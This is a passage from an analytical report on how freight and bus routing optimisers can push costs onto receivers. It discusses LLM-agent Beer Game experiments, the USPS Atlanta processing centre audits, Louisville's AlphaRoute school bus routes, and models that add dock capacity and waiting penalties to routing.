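The cap alone achieved much of this, reducing the average cost by 22% and the cost of the worst run by 45%. It also made costs about as consistent as training did. A firm that can't retrain its model, or can't get cost data from its trading partners, could still use a cap.

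According to the abstract, the improvement came from system-level rewards, which score every agent on the combined cost of all four firms. But the results section says that the researchers tested four types of reward and used the best one for the main results. That reward scored each decision only on the later costs of the firm that made it, although the four firms shared a model that learned from the experience of all of them.

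In another experiment, the researchers trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs. The chain then cost more than it had with the untrained model, and extreme orders remained. Local optimisation can't explain this failure by itself, because the successful training also used each firm's own costs. Each separate model learned from only one position in the chain, which may have mattered more.

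The system-level reward did worse than the local one, perhaps because it is a poor measure of any single firm's decisions. A retailer that orders well still gets a poor score if the factory blunders. Some training methods address this by rewarding an agent for its own contribution to the total. A firm's own costs in the Beer Game are also more informative than a freight bill. If a retailer orders erratically and its supplier runs out, the retailer pays for the shortage later, whereas a router that overloads a dock may never pay for the queue.

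### One strong agent in a weaker team

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) mixed agents of different ability. They used two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and two stronger ones, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which reason step by step before answering. For each model family, they ran one team of four ordinary agents, one team of four strong agents, and four mixed teams, each with one strong agent in a different position. Every team played 32 games of 20 periods, with customer demand varying randomly between 0 and 8 cases.

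The researchers repeated the games with shared information, so every agent saw the stock and shortages of all four firms. The table gives the average total cost for the unmixed teams.

| Team | DeepSeek, own data only | DeepSeek, shared data | GPT, own data only | GPT, shared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary agents | 751 | 585 | 642 | 586 |
| Four strong agents | 487 | 407 | 567 | 412 |

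Without shared data, replacing all four agents reduced the cost by 35% for DeepSeek and 12% for GPT. Sharing data reduced it by 9% to 27%. Combining the two changes gave the lowest cost in both model families.

The closest parallel to the freight problem in these experiments came from replacing one ordinary agent with a strong one. When agents saw only their own data, a strong wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer paid less than the agent it replaced, but the chain as a whole paid more than it had with four ordinary agents. A strong retailer did not have this effect, and orders became somewhat steadier. *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a short conference version of the study, reports the same pattern of costs for DeepSeek.

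Jiang and colleagues attribute the result partly to short-sightedness. To see how agents responded to stock on hand and stock on the way, they fitted a regression adapted from one that John Sterman used for human players in 1989. A sound policy gives the two equal weight, since both will be available to sell. Every team, including those of strong agents with shared data, gave too little weight to stock on the way.

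The study also includes human data from a 2023 replication at two American universities. The variance of human orders averaged 8,434 at one and 1,148 at the other, compared with 29 to 58 for the unmixed AI teams without shared data. The medians were much closer, at about 20 and 31 for the human teams and 12 to 23 for the agents. Typical games were therefore fairly similar, and a few human games with extremely variable orders account for most of the gap in the averages.

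### Sharing data with one neighbour

Firms rarely share their stock levels with their whole supply chain. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared data sharing between only two neighbouring firms with full sharing and no sharing. They used DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5-32B and Llama 3.1-8B, again running 32 games of 20 periods for each set-up.

Order variance fell under every arrangement. The researchers say that sharing between two firms can bring benefits comparable to full transparency, which would be encouraging for a supplier and a receiver who want to exchange dock data without involving anyone else. But the paper reports the statistical significance of each reduction rather than its size, and two significant reductions can differ in size.

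The researchers then started with four Llama agents and replaced the two data-sharing agents with stronger models. Orders became about as steady as those of an all-Qwen team. Stronger models helped here but raised total cost in the other study, perhaps because the stronger agents here had better data. The comparison is loose, since this study replaced two agents and measured order variance, while the other replaced one and measured both order variance and cost.

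Giving agents more data doesn't always help. When Long and colleagues told every agent the current customer demand, costs fell by 7% to 38%. Sharing data on stock levels and goods in transit brought little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse. But in Jiang and colleagues' study of mixed-ability teams, sharing stock and shortage data cut average order variance by 31% to 56% for the unmixed teams. The two studies used different models, demand patterns and instructions, and it isn't clear which of these explains the conflict.

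### Weak reasoning, missing information or a local objective

A supply chain can have high costs because its agents reason badly, because they lack information they need, or because their objective is local and counts only one firm's costs. These problems need different remedies. A better model fixes bad reasoning, but it might not help with a local objective, or might pursue that objective more effectively.

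Researchers can test for weak reasoning by changing the model while keeping the data and instructions the same. The comparison between four ordinary and four strong agents did this and showed that reasoning matters. *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a set of tests for business decisions, better isolates one agent's ability. A language model plays one firm in the Beer Game while fixed equations run the other three, so every model tested has partners with the same ordering rules.

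Long and colleagues' experiment with current customer demand is a fairly good test of the effect of missing information, because the agents received one extra fact and kept the same task. The shared-data games in the mixed-ability study are harder to interpret. In those games, the researchers also told agents to make "globally optimal decisions", so either the shared data or the new objective could have lowered the costs.

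None of these experiments cleanly isolates the effect of a local objective. Jiang and colleagues describe their agents as self-interested because a strong upstream agent lowered its own cost but raised the total. But an agent that sees only its own firm can't tell how its orders affect the others, even if it is trying to help them. The results also suggest an information problem because the strong agent did harm when placed at the three firms that see only other firms' orders, but not at the retailer, which sees real demand. Its objective was the same in all four positions.

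The wording of an instruction can make an agent's objective unclear. In their standard instruction, Long and colleagues asked an agent to minimise "your total supply chain costs", which could mean its own costs or everyone's. GPT-4o mini's cost fell by 44% when they instead asked for the lowest weighted average of shortage and stock costs. They call the effect on newer models negligible, but their cost table shows a 15% fall for Llama 4 Maverick, a 22% rise for GPT-5 mini and a 70% rise for Qwen.

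A cleaner test would give the same model the same data in every game, but tell it to minimise its own firm's costs in half the games and the whole chain's costs in the other half. The training experiments could similarly give four separate models a system-level reward. If the chain still performed badly, the local reward would not have been the main cause.

### From ordering stock to hiring trucks

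The Beer Game has one product, one firm at each stage, and no trucks, appointments or dock doors. A firm that receives 400 cases in a week pays to store them but not to unload them, and the cases never wait in a queue. The experiments therefore can't measure the cost that a router shifts to the receiver's dock.

The freight experiment closest to this topic is about the choice of carrier. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 shippers, run by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 20 carriers with limited daily capacity. On each of 30 days, every shipper had one load to move and ranked three carriers. The load went to the highest-ranked of the three with room. If none had room, the load stayed behind and the shipper paid a delay cost. Carriers raised their prices when demand exceeded their capacity.

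On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to the same carrier. The carriers' combined capacity was 1.3 times the expected demand, so the crowding came from the agents' similar choices rather than a shortage of trucks. All three companies' models favoured the same carrier, and dividing the shippers among the three models had no clearly detectable effect. Prices then rose at the crowded carrier and pushed some shippers elsewhere. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity reduced concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' net benefit.

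This supports the concern that freight agents with similar models could all pick the same cheap hour at a dock. It also suggests that publishing slot availability might help, though Ezaki and colleagues didn't model receiving sites. An overbooked carrier can reject a load before the truck sets off, but staff at a dock without a strict appointment system often find out about the crowding when the trucks are already at the gate.

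Other experiments cover parts of the problem. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025), 18 language-model agents chose routes through a network like Braess's, with and without the extra road. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes an agent that responds to equipment alarms at a fulfilment centre's outbound dock. Agents in *Late Autumn* (2026) rewrote the planning software for robots inside a warehouse and raised throughput by 22% to 60%. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured both the freight bill and the queue when language-model agents route trucks to a receiving dock.

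## Audits of two routing programmes: Atlanta mail and Louisville school buses

Auditors of real programmes can measure crowded docks and late vehicles, but they can rarely change the transport plan and hold everything else fixed, as researchers can in a simulation. Two American programmes resemble the freight problem. In February 2024 the US Postal Service merged mail processing around Atlanta, Georgia, partly to cut transport costs, and trucks then queued for hours at the new building. In August 2023 the school district of Louisville, Kentucky, introduced software-designed bus routes that needed fewer drivers, and most of the arrivals it recorded on the first day of school were late.

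Neither programme is a documented case of an AI freight router overloading a receiver. Managers drew up the Atlanta plan, and Atlanta's auditors do not blame an AI router. Louisville did use an optimiser, but for school buses rather than freight.

### A single hub for Atlanta's mail

The Postal Service plans to spend $40 billion on a new network based on about 60 large regional centres. Each centre takes over work from several smaller sites to reduce transport costs and make the service more reliable. Eleven facilities handled the Atlanta region's mail before its new centre opened on 24 February 2024. According to the USPS Office of Inspector General's audit, *Effectiveness of the New Regional Processing and Distribution Center in Atlanta, GA* (2024), the project cost over $250 million, and managers expected it to save about $3 billion over 30 years.

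Two other transport initiatives began at about the same time. In one, called "Go East/Go West", the Postal Service planned to combine long-distance mail at ten hubs so that it could send full trailers across the country instead of part-filled ones, much as the food maker in the soup example held pallets to fill a truck. Managers chose Atlanta as a hub in the weeks before the new centre opened. The building's designers hadn't allowed for the extra containers, which staff had to sort, store or move from arriving trailers to departing ones.

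The other initiative, Local Transportation Optimization (later Regional Transportation Optimization), reduced the number of truck trips to post offices. At designated offices more than 50 miles from a processing centre, trucks collected mail the day after it came in instead of the same day. This change requires only a new timetable, not an optimiser. The added delay could have lowered the region's on-time scores even without congestion at the Atlanta dock, but the USPS Office of Inspector General could not isolate its effect.

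### Fewer trailers than planned, and still a queue

| Measure | Plan or goal | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Trailers loaded and unloaded per day | About 960 | 720 on average in the first 12 weeks |
| Wait at the gate | None at most postal sites | Four hours on average for 204 of 977 drivers with GPS records |
| Time at the door to load or unload | 30 minutes | Three hours on average |
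| First-Class Mail on time | 92.5% | 36% at the lowest point, about 80% in early June |
| Overtime at the centre | No figure given | 13% of all hours worked in the first 12 weeks |

Across the whole Atlanta region, overtime was 176% higher than in the same period a year earlier. Some drivers waited up to 13 hours.

The four-hour average wait at the gate covers only the 21% of sampled drivers who had a long wait, so it overstates the typical wait. The sample is also small. The centre handled about 60,000 trailers in 12 weeks, at 720 a day, and only 28% of trailers had devices that recorded their arrival at the gate.

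A dock that could really handle 960 trailers a day would have run at 75% of capacity with 720, and Kingman's utilisation factor at 75% is only 3. Waits of several hours therefore suggest that the centre could handle far fewer than 960, that trailers arrived in bunches, or both. The Postal Service's own review, 30 days after the opening, found that managers hadn't matched the inflow of mail to dock operations or planned transport schedules far enough ahead, which gives some support to each explanation. The auditors don't report arrivals by the hour, so their figures don't show how much each contributed.

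Much of the trouble came from a lack of floor space rather than a lack of free doors. According to the USPS Office of Inspector General, drivers could not unload until the sorting operation had cleared enough space. Forklifts had little room to move, and staff couldn't keep the oldest mail at the front. On 25 March the auditors photographed mail dated 11 March still waiting to be processed. A scheduling model that counted only free doors would not have accounted for the lack of floor space.

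The Postal Service, which had planned the transport, bore some of the cost itself because it must pay contracted drivers for the time it delays them. Long waits also made drivers late for their next trips or made them miss those trips. McKean wanted departments to apply the test that senior managers use, but having the same senior managers responsible for the trucks and the dock was not enough to prevent these delays. The modernisation team had planned to leave full trailers in the yard without their drivers and bring each one to a door when there was space, but managers at the centre told the auditors that they were unaware of any such plan.

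### Staff, supervisors and floor space

The queues had several possible causes unrelated to transport savings. Under the dock's new design, workers put packages straight from the trailer onto conveyor belts. This left little room to store mail when the machines fell behind, and the USPS Office of Inspector General judged the area too small for the volume that arrived.

About 1,500 employees started work at the centre on the day it opened, most without training or knowledge of its layout. Some took mail to the wrong machines. The dock coordinators didn't know how to operate the doors correctly or record a trailer's status. The centre also opened with 42 (57%) of its front-line supervisory posts vacant. Over the first 12 weeks, unplanned absences left it short by the equivalent of 189 employees a week.

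Any of these problems would have slowed unloading even if every truck had arrived on time and half full. The extra hub traffic added to the congestion, but the auditors don't estimate how much.

During the peak season at the end of 2024, managers diverted some hub trailers from Atlanta to Indianapolis and others to a nearby annex. *Network Changes* (2025), a follow-up audit by the USPS Office of Inspector General, reported that the building was still gridlocked during evening and early-morning visits in December and March. This suggests that hub traffic was not the only cause, but the evidence is imperfect because the number of packages was also rising.

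The follow-up audit also compares Atlanta with two other regional centres. Richmond, Virginia, opened earlier and had similar trouble with staffing, training and supervision. Portland, Oregon, had no major service problems. Its managers had applied the lessons from Richmond and moved operations into the building in stages.

Portland shows that merging mail processing doesn't have to overload the new site, but the staged launch may not be the reason, because better preparation or local conditions could also explain the result. Atlanta had also tried a partly staged launch, moving some package work into the building from October 2023. Managers wanted to move the staff gradually too, but that would have broken union agreements, so everybody moved on the same day.

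### Atlanta a year later

Mail service had mostly recovered by the spring of 2025. In the 15 weeks before the centre opened, 80.40% of First-Class Mail in the district arrived on time. The figure fell to 60.20% in the centre's first 15 weeks, then averaged 80.37% from June 2024 to April 2025. That was still below the Postal Service's target, which it had lowered to 88%.

The dock was still slow. Between the opening and March 2025, almost 45% of trailers took longer than the 30-minute goal to load or unload, and about 12% took over four hours. The annex, a leased building two miles away, helped receive and store mail. Auditors visiting in December 2024 saw more than 50 trailers waiting to unload there, so part of the queue had moved to the annex.

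The original investment plan didn't include the annex. The Postal Service also leased parking for another 75 trailers. The USPS Office of Inspector General estimated the extra cost of supporting the centre to be at least $4.4 million a year, but called it sensible to use a building that would otherwise have been idle.

The centre was also processing nearly 20% more packages than projected, a volume that planners hadn't expected until 2031. The auditors attribute the increase to the centre's role as a transfer hub and to the success of a new parcel service. The success of that service would have strained the centre under any transport plan.

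The follow-up audit is best known for its $16.1 million of "questioned costs". This figure covers three items of spending that the auditors thought were unnecessary or poorly controlled, not the cost of the congestion.

| Item | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overtime | $8.2 million | Supervisors had not approved about 182,000 hours |
| Extra truck trips | $5.9 million | The trips were not in the regular schedule |
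| Cancelled truck trips | $2.0 million | The Postal Service cancelled 5,934 contracted trips unnecessarily |

The total leaves out the annex, the late mail and the time drivers lost. Managers also disputed the overtime figure, saying that the workload justified the hours and that supervisors had merely failed to approve them in the timekeeping system. The auditors replied that without approvals nobody could tell whether all the overtime was necessary.

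The extra trips are most closely connected to routing, since the merger was meant to simplify transport but was followed by $5.9 million of unscheduled trips. Trailers were about 34% full, against a goal of 61%.

The Postal Service had projected net savings of $22 million in the 2026 financial year and nearly $67 million in 2027. Transport accounted for only about 7% of the gross savings projected for 2026, and labour for most of the rest. Atlanta is therefore a weak example of freight savings causing losses at the receiving dock. The USPS Office of Inspector General doubted that the Postal Service would achieve all the labour savings, because hours worked in the region had risen by 2% in the first year. Transport costs also rose, by over $1.6 million between the 2023 and 2024 financial years.

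Nobody could have compared the freight saving with the dock cost, because most of the centre's transport costs went into the accounts of other facilities. Local managers said they didn't know about this. The auditors concluded that this accounting made it impossible to know what the centre spent on trucks.

Postal managers rejected the conclusion that the centre couldn't handle its mail, blamed winter storms for some of the disruption, and pointed out that they had expanded the yard. By August 2026, the web page for *Network Changes* listed all eight of the audit's recommendations as closed, including three that managers had initially opposed. These closures are administrative and don't provide a new measurement of the queue or the savings.

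### Louisville's objective: fewer buses

The Louisville case has a much clearer link to an optimiser. Jefferson County Public Schools, the district that includes Louisville, had about 93,000 students at 161 sites and too few bus drivers. In 2021 it hired AlphaRoute, a routing company, to redesign school start times and bus routes. Staggered start times let a district use one bus for several schools each morning. AlphaRoute's contracts and purchase orders came to $858,167.

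The new routes and start times took effect on 9 August 2023, the same day as a new school choice plan that gave many families more options. The first day went so badly that the district commissioned an investigation, published as Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*.

AlphaRoute told the school board that its proposals came from algorithms and mathematical modelling, which could describe either machine learning or ordinary optimisation software. The harm didn't depend on which the company used, because any optimiser with the same objective and estimates would face the same problem.

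AlphaRoute began by sending the district a questionnaire about its goals and limits. The district wrote that its main goal was to "increase overall efficiency in order to improve student experience", and gave later start times for older students, less crowded buses and shorter rides as examples. AlphaRoute replied with a note that began with "reduce bus count" and then covered which schools should start early or late.

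The number of buses was a proxy objective. It reflected the driver shortage well, but a plan could reduce it by making rides longer or schedules tighter. Prismatic's complaint that AlphaRoute's note ignored crowding and ride times is a little too strong, because AlphaRoute set limits on both. It planned for at most 60 middle-school or 55 high-school students on a bus, and at most 70 minutes on board, or 90 for students at magnet schools, which draw from a wide area. But a limit doesn't reward a shorter ride, so a plan with a 69-minute ride would score the same as one with a 30-minute ride if both used the same number of buses.

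### Half the time at every stop

The district hesitated over several of the timings in the questionnaire and put question marks after three of them. AlphaRoute then noted shorter times.

| Input | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time for each student who gets on or off | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Time at a school before the next run | Probably 5 to 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
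| Arrival before the morning bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before afternoon dismissal | Ideally 15 to 20 minutes | 0 minutes |

All these changes made it easier to find a plan with few buses but harder for drivers to carry it out. Suppose a bus makes 12 stops and picks up 36 students. By the district's figures, the stops take 12 × 60 + 36 × 10 = 1,080 seconds, or 18 minutes. By AlphaRoute's figures, they take 9 minutes.

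If the district's figures are right, the bus loses 9 minutes on every run. It is due at each school 5 minutes before the bell, so it reaches the first school 4 minutes after the bell. It starts the next run 9 minutes behind and loses another 9, so it is 13 minutes late for the bell at the second school and 22 minutes late at the third. This assumes three similar runs with no spare time between them. Nobody appears to have measured how long Louisville's stops took, so the example can show how the error would build up but can't show how large it was.

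The district's records fit this pattern. GPS data from 9 August show that 45% of bus arrivals were after the bell at schools starting at 7:40 a.m., 74% at those starting at 8:40 and 82% at those starting at 9:40. In a survey four months later, 56% of principals at the earliest-starting schools and none at the latest-starting schools said that their last morning bus arrived by the bell. But when Prismatic visited 12 schools in January 2024, late buses were about equally common at all three start times.

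Drivers also had more runs, and so more chances to fall behind. Most had previously done two each morning and two each afternoon. Under the new plan, 324 of the 564 afternoon buses had four or more runs.

Ridership data was another weak input. The software needed an estimate of how many students would take each bus, but the district apparently supplied a list of all eligible students. The district counted actual riders only once a year, as the state required, and one of its leaders told Prismatic that it relied on "gut feeling". AlphaRoute asked for ridership data in June 2023, after the district had set the start times.

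This error had the opposite effect to the stop times, because reserving seats for students who never ride uses more buses than necessary. Anne Arundel County in Maryland plans from actual ridership and deliberately assigns some buses more students than they can hold. It needed 519 buses for about 64,000 eligible students, while Louisville needed up to 564 for about 63,000. Better ridership data might therefore have let Louisville keep its bus count low and give drivers more time.

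### Forty minutes that cost the optimiser nothing

Afternoon pickup at schools is the closest parallel to the receiving dock. The questionnaire asked how late a bus could arrive after dismissal. The district's answers ranged from 40 minutes to an hour, and AlphaRoute's draft schedule used 40 minutes. Prismatic calls the question unusual. Of the seven other districts it surveyed, 86% said they aimed to have every bus ready at the dismissal bell.

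Such a limit works like a delivery window, so an optimiser that counts only buses rates an arrival 35 minutes after dismissal the same as one on time. School staff, who were outside the system boundary, had to look after the children for those 35 minutes.

The Louisville plan assigned many buses to two or more schools that finished at the same time. This applied to 335 of the 1,429 afternoon assignments, or 23%. Children at the second school therefore had to wait even if the driver made no mistakes and met no traffic.

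District staff told Prismatic that they thought AlphaRoute knew the 40-minute limit was only for exceptional cases. The 2022–23 routes had allowed 55 minutes, so the new limit was nominally stricter, but the plan did damage by relying on it so often.

AlphaRoute also saved buses by giving most of them different routes in the morning and afternoon, which Louisville had not done before. Its staff believed that keeping the routes the same would require 10% more buses. Prismatic estimates that between 80% and 90% of routes changed between morning and afternoon, so a child might ride home with a different driver and a different group of children.

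The bus count didn't measure all of the district's own transport costs. In December 2023 its buses drove 999,211 miles, 45% more than in December 2022, although both months had 16 school days. Prismatic attributes the increase mainly to the new routes, but some of it may have come from the school choice plan.

### What the district saw before the first day

In January 2023, AlphaRoute sent the district a proposal for about 570 buses. A year earlier, officials had told the school board that the district ran 770 routes. AlphaRoute warned in its message of "longer walking distances" and "longer time on bus for students". The message included a list of start times and charts of how many buses would be on the road through the day, but no figures for how many students would walk further or how much longer their rides would be. District leaders could therefore see how much the proxy, the number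 of buses, would improve, but knew only that walks and rides would get longer. The board approved the new start times in March.

The district usually finished its routes by 1 July and had expected most of AlphaRoute's in March. The company delivered incomplete routes on 10 July and final ones around 17 July, about three weeks before school started. An AlphaRoute representative later told Prismatic that the final routes were only supposed to be about 80% complete.

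The district had largely kept its transportation department out of the planning. When the department's coordinators finally saw the routes in July, they found many buses that would arrive late according to the plan itself. The routes also had plain errors:

- they overlooked two schools;
- about 1,500 students who had permission to stay at their old schools had no stops;
- special education students at five schools had no stops;
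- some children would have to cross large roads without a crosswalk;
- some directions sent buses into Indiana and back.

The coordinators worked for 35 days in a row to fix what they could. Several days before school opened, district leaders had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late, but they went ahead.

On 9 August, 68% of morning arrivals with GPS data came after the bell. In the afternoon, 57% came after dismissal and 16% were more than 45 minutes late. These figures probably include some arrivals that were on time, because the district hadn't set up the GPS boundaries around schools correctly. One principal reported that a bus left 40 children half a mile from their daycare centre. Drivers had to follow route sheets of more than 30 pages instead of the usual 12 or so, sometimes through areas they didn't know. Months later, some staff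 said drivers were still working up to 12 hours a day.

### The dispute over 5,000 extra stops

AlphaRoute's main defence was that the district had changed its plan. The company said that 5,000 stops had been added to the system between early July and the start of school, and that nobody had updated the travel times on some of those routes or adjusted the buses' later trips to match.

Prismatic answers that many of the stops were necessary to repair AlphaRoute's own mistakes. It gives an estimate for each kind of repair.

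| Reason for adding stops | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Students who had stayed at their old schools and had no stops | 3,000 |
| Students with a stop only in the morning or only in the afternoon | 1,250 |
| Missing daycare and after-school stops | 298 |
| The two schools left out | 200 |
| Stops on the wrong side of the road | 200 |
| Buses with too many students | 70 |

These add up to 5,018. The number of stops in the system rose by 5,026, from 33,363 to 38,389, so the repairs appear to explain almost all of the increase. The match is less convincing than it looks because the estimate of 3,000 gives each of the 1,500 students a separate stop in each direction, although some could probably have shared. The categories may also overlap, and neither the company nor the district could explain exactly why staff had added each stop.

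AlphaRoute could still be right that the added stops delayed buses. A stop that corrects an error takes as long as any other, and if nobody recalculates the schedule, every later run on that bus starts late. Coordinators who added stops by hand sometimes estimated the extra time with Google Maps or Waze. These hurried corrections probably did make some buses later, but the coordinators had found late arrivals in the plan as soon as they received it, so the added stops can't explain all of the delay.

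District staff said in their defence that the late delivery left them no time to check every route. They had also sent AlphaRoute stop changes for about 17,000 students and expected the July plan to include them, but the district apparently never received written confirmation that AlphaRoute had made the changes.

Officials had told the school board that Louisville had one of the most complicated school transport systems in the country, and AlphaRoute's staff agreed. Prismatic disagreed, and found several other districts with a similar size, mix of city and countryside, or range of school options. It also criticised the district for giving AlphaRoute vague instructions and for accepting summaries that didn't show whether the routes would work.

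Boston had a similar dispute in December 2017, before its plan took effect. The school district announced new start times produced by an algorithm from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then dropped the plan that month after parents protested. Parents could object because they could see from the list of start times how the plan would harm them. Louisville families also learned the start times months ahead, but much of the harm came from the routes, which the district didn't publish until 24 July.

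### Tracing the cause

Both programmes changed several things at once. Atlanta got a new building, a new workforce and new transport schedules within a few weeks. Louisville introduced new routes, start times and school choices on a single day, and staff were still approving school places in August. Comparing results before and after can show that service got worse, but not how much each change contributed. Neither city had a comparable site that kept the old transport plan but changed everything else.

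The Louisville investigators could read the optimiser's inputs and its plan, so they didn't need a comparison group to establish that a bus scheduled to collect children from two schools at 3:20 p.m. would be late for one of them. The plan is much stronger evidence of a shifted burden than the rise in late arrivals, although it applies only to waits that were planned. The Atlanta auditors published no equivalent record of who had chosen each trailer's arrival time, and why.

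Investigators also depend on what people remember and are willing to tell them. Prismatic conducted 101 interviews, but most district staff had not kept notes of meetings or of the reasons for their decisions, and a few feared retaliation if their answers got back to the district. This limits what the investigation can establish where the company's documents conflict with what district staff remember, such as on who agreed to the 40-minute limit.

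Two audits can't show how common such failures are. The district commissioned the Louisville investigation because the first day of school had gone badly, and a city whose new bus software worked well would have had less reason to pay for one.

Overloading is harder to document in private freight. The Postal Service and the Louisville schools are public bodies, and published reports described their problems. A private distribution centre with the same queue might settle the matter with its suppliers and publish nothing. Even an internal investigation would often need the supplier's routing records as well as the receiver's labour costs. A shortage of published cases would therefore be poor evidence that routing software rarely overloads docks.

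## Building receiving capacity into the optimiser: constraints and prices

The objective in Louisville's optimiser included no penalty for the time children waited after school. Freight planners can avoid the same mistake by including the receiving dock in the routing model. They can cap the number of trucks that arrive each hour, simulate the queue at the doors, or add a penalty to the objective for the waiting that the routes cause.

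### Caps and unloading times

A cap is the easiest to add. In the routing problem, *yᵣ* equals 1 if the planner buys trip *r*. Let *aᵣₜ* equal 1 if that trip brings a truck to the site in hour *t*, and let *Kₜ* be the number of trucks the site will accept in that hour. The cap is then

Σᵣ *aᵣₜ yᵣ* ≤ *Kₜ* for every hour *t*

A limit on the receiver's slots has the same form as the limit on each carrier's trucks, so the solver needs no new method. But it counts trucks rather than unloading work. In the earlier unloading example, two half-empty trailers took a crew 68 minutes and one full trailer of mixed products took 82. A router short of slots would choose the full trailer, which uses one slot instead of two but takes more of the crew's time. Planners can fix this by counting door-minutes, so that a site with four doors offers 240 an hour and each trip uses as many as its load needs.

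A cap also doesn't show what happens when a truck runs late or unloading continues into the next hour. Horváth and Tamási (2024), in *A general modeling and simulation framework for dynamic vehicle routing*, call dock limits "inter-route constraints" because vehicles on different routes can make each other wait. A planner can't work out the timing of one route without considering the others, which is one reason Horváth and Tamási built an open-source simulator for such problems.

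A routing model can include unloading times but ignore queues. In *The Pickup and Delivery Problem with Crossdock for Perishable Goods*, Gkiotsalitis and Nikolopoulou (2023) plan routes through a site where vehicles exchange goods, and each vehicle takes a fixed time to unload plus some time per item. The model doesn't limit how many vehicles can unload at once, so ten trucks arriving together would all start unloading immediately. Its objective counts only the vehicles' running costs.

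### Simulating the queue before it forms

*A cost function approximation method for dynamic vehicle routing* (Horváth, Kis and Györgyi, 2024) does model the queue. It uses a benchmark based on 30 days of data from Huawei, whose vehicles carry goods between 153 factories with six doors each. Orders appear during the day and are due within four hours. Docking takes half an hour before unloading starts, and a standard pallet takes a minute to unload, so even a small delivery occupies a door for more than half an hour.

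The router makes a new plan every 10 minutes:

1. It takes the previous plan and removes the finished tasks.
2. It adds the new orders one at a time, urgent ones first. For each order it tries every allowed position on every vehicle's route and picks the cheapest.
3. It moves or swaps groups of orders between routes and keeps the changes that lower the cost. It stops when no change helps or nine minutes have passed.

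To find the cost of a possible plan, the router simulates all the vehicles' arrivals and departures in time order. A truck docks on arrival if the factory has a free door. Otherwise, the simulation lists the trucks already there in order of departure. If the factory has *c* doors and *k* trucks are already there, the new truck can dock when truck number *k* − *c* + 1 on the list leaves.

Suppose a factory has two doors and three trucks, due to leave at 9:10, 9:30 and 9:50. The third is still waiting for a door and will take the one that comes free at 9:10. A fourth truck that arrives at 9:05 has to wait until the second truck leaves at 9:30. If it needs 40 minutes at the door, it leaves at 10:10. The simulation uses that time to calculate when the truck will reach its next stop, so a delay at one dock carries through to later docks.

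The router computes a weighted sum of distance, late deliveries, time spent waiting for a door, and the number of idle vehicles. Waiting needs its own weight, even though the sum already includes late deliveries, because the router only has the orders placed so far. A truck in a queue might not make any of those orders late, but it can't collect an urgent order that appears 20 minutes later.

### Benchmark results for the waiting penalty

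The table shows the average score without penalties and with each penalty alone. Lower scores are better. The waiting penalty is three-quarters of the lateness weight.

| Orders and vehicles | No penalty | Waiting penalty | Idle-vehicle penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 orders, 5 vehicles | 31,708 | 31,708 | 28,533 |
| 1,000 orders, 50 vehicles | 11,597 | 11,226 | 2,970 |
| 2,000 orders, 50 vehicles | 49,012 | 49,841 | 21,920 |
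| 3,000 orders, 100 vehicles | 1,076,526 | 769,756 | 4,856,878 |
| 4,000 orders, 100 vehicles | 11,605,755 | 4,412,836 | 15,046,689 |

The waiting penalty makes no difference to the smallest fleets, because five vehicles can't fill six doors. With 100 vehicles, it lowered the score by 28% on days with 3,000 orders and 62% on days with 4,000. On one of the busiest days, 34 to 48 of the 100 vehicles were waiting for a door throughout a seven-and-a-half-hour period without the penalty. With it, there were never more than 10. Both versions simulated the docks, so the improvement comes from adding the penalty.

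The idle-vehicle penalty was useful for fleets of 50 but more than quadrupled the score at 3,000 orders, probably because it sends more vehicles to docks that are already full. A freight manager who wants every truck to keep moving could cause the same problem.

With both penalties, Horváth and colleagues beat the best published method by 54% on average. About 97% of that improvement comes from the days with 4,000 orders, where scores are in the millions. The published method did better on three of the smaller groups. Horváth and colleagues chose the weights using the same 64 test days on which they report results, which probably makes their method look slightly better than it is. The score measures distance and lateness, so it doesn't show whether the receiving crews' costs fell.

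### Joint planning and harder computation

The nine-minute limit reflects the earlier objection that adding docks makes a hard problem harder. *Optimizing a Worldwide-Scale Shipper Transportation Planning in a Carmaker Inbound Supply Chain* (2025) reports that, even without docks, a leading exact solver could handle only tiny versions of a carmaker's transport problem and failed on the version labelled "Small". The paper instead uses a search that finds good plans without proving them optimal.

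When the carmaker planned its intercontinental transport first and its transport within continents afterwards, the resulting plan still cost about 2.5% more than a joint plan. This suggests that the gain from joint planning might be small when the stages interact only moderately. The figure doesn't measure the value of including a dock, because both stages are transport.

On the outbound side, *Integrated Optimization of Automated Warehouse Operations and Last-Mile Transport* (2026) plans an automated warehouse of limited speed together with the scooters and motorcycles that collect from it. In one example, batches of orders from 18:55, 19:00 and 19:05 took an average of 15, 10 and 5 minutes to process, and all three left together. A receiving site would instead need truck arrivals timed to match the crew's capacity.

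### How many trucks to move

A planner who knows the cost of waiting can calculate how many trucks the router should move. In the earlier twenty-truck example, a dock unloads 2.5 trucks an hour, and the router saves $100 on each truck it moves into the first two hours. Moving eight trucks saves $800 but causes $1,167 in waiting costs.

Suppose the router moves *m* trucks instead, where *m* is at least 1. During the first two hours, 4 + *m* trucks arrive and the dock unloads 5, so *m* − 1 are waiting at the end. The queue then shrinks by (*m* + 4)/8 trucks an hour. The area of the triangle gives the total waiting time:

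(*m* − 1) + 4(*m* − 1)²/(*m* + 4) truck-hours

| Trucks moved, *m* | Truck-hours of waiting | Cost added by the last truck, at $50 an hour | Freight saving minus waiting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0 | +$100 |
| 2 | 1.67 | $83 | +$117 |
| 3 | 4.29 | $131 | +$86 |
| 4 | 7.50 | $161 | +$25 |
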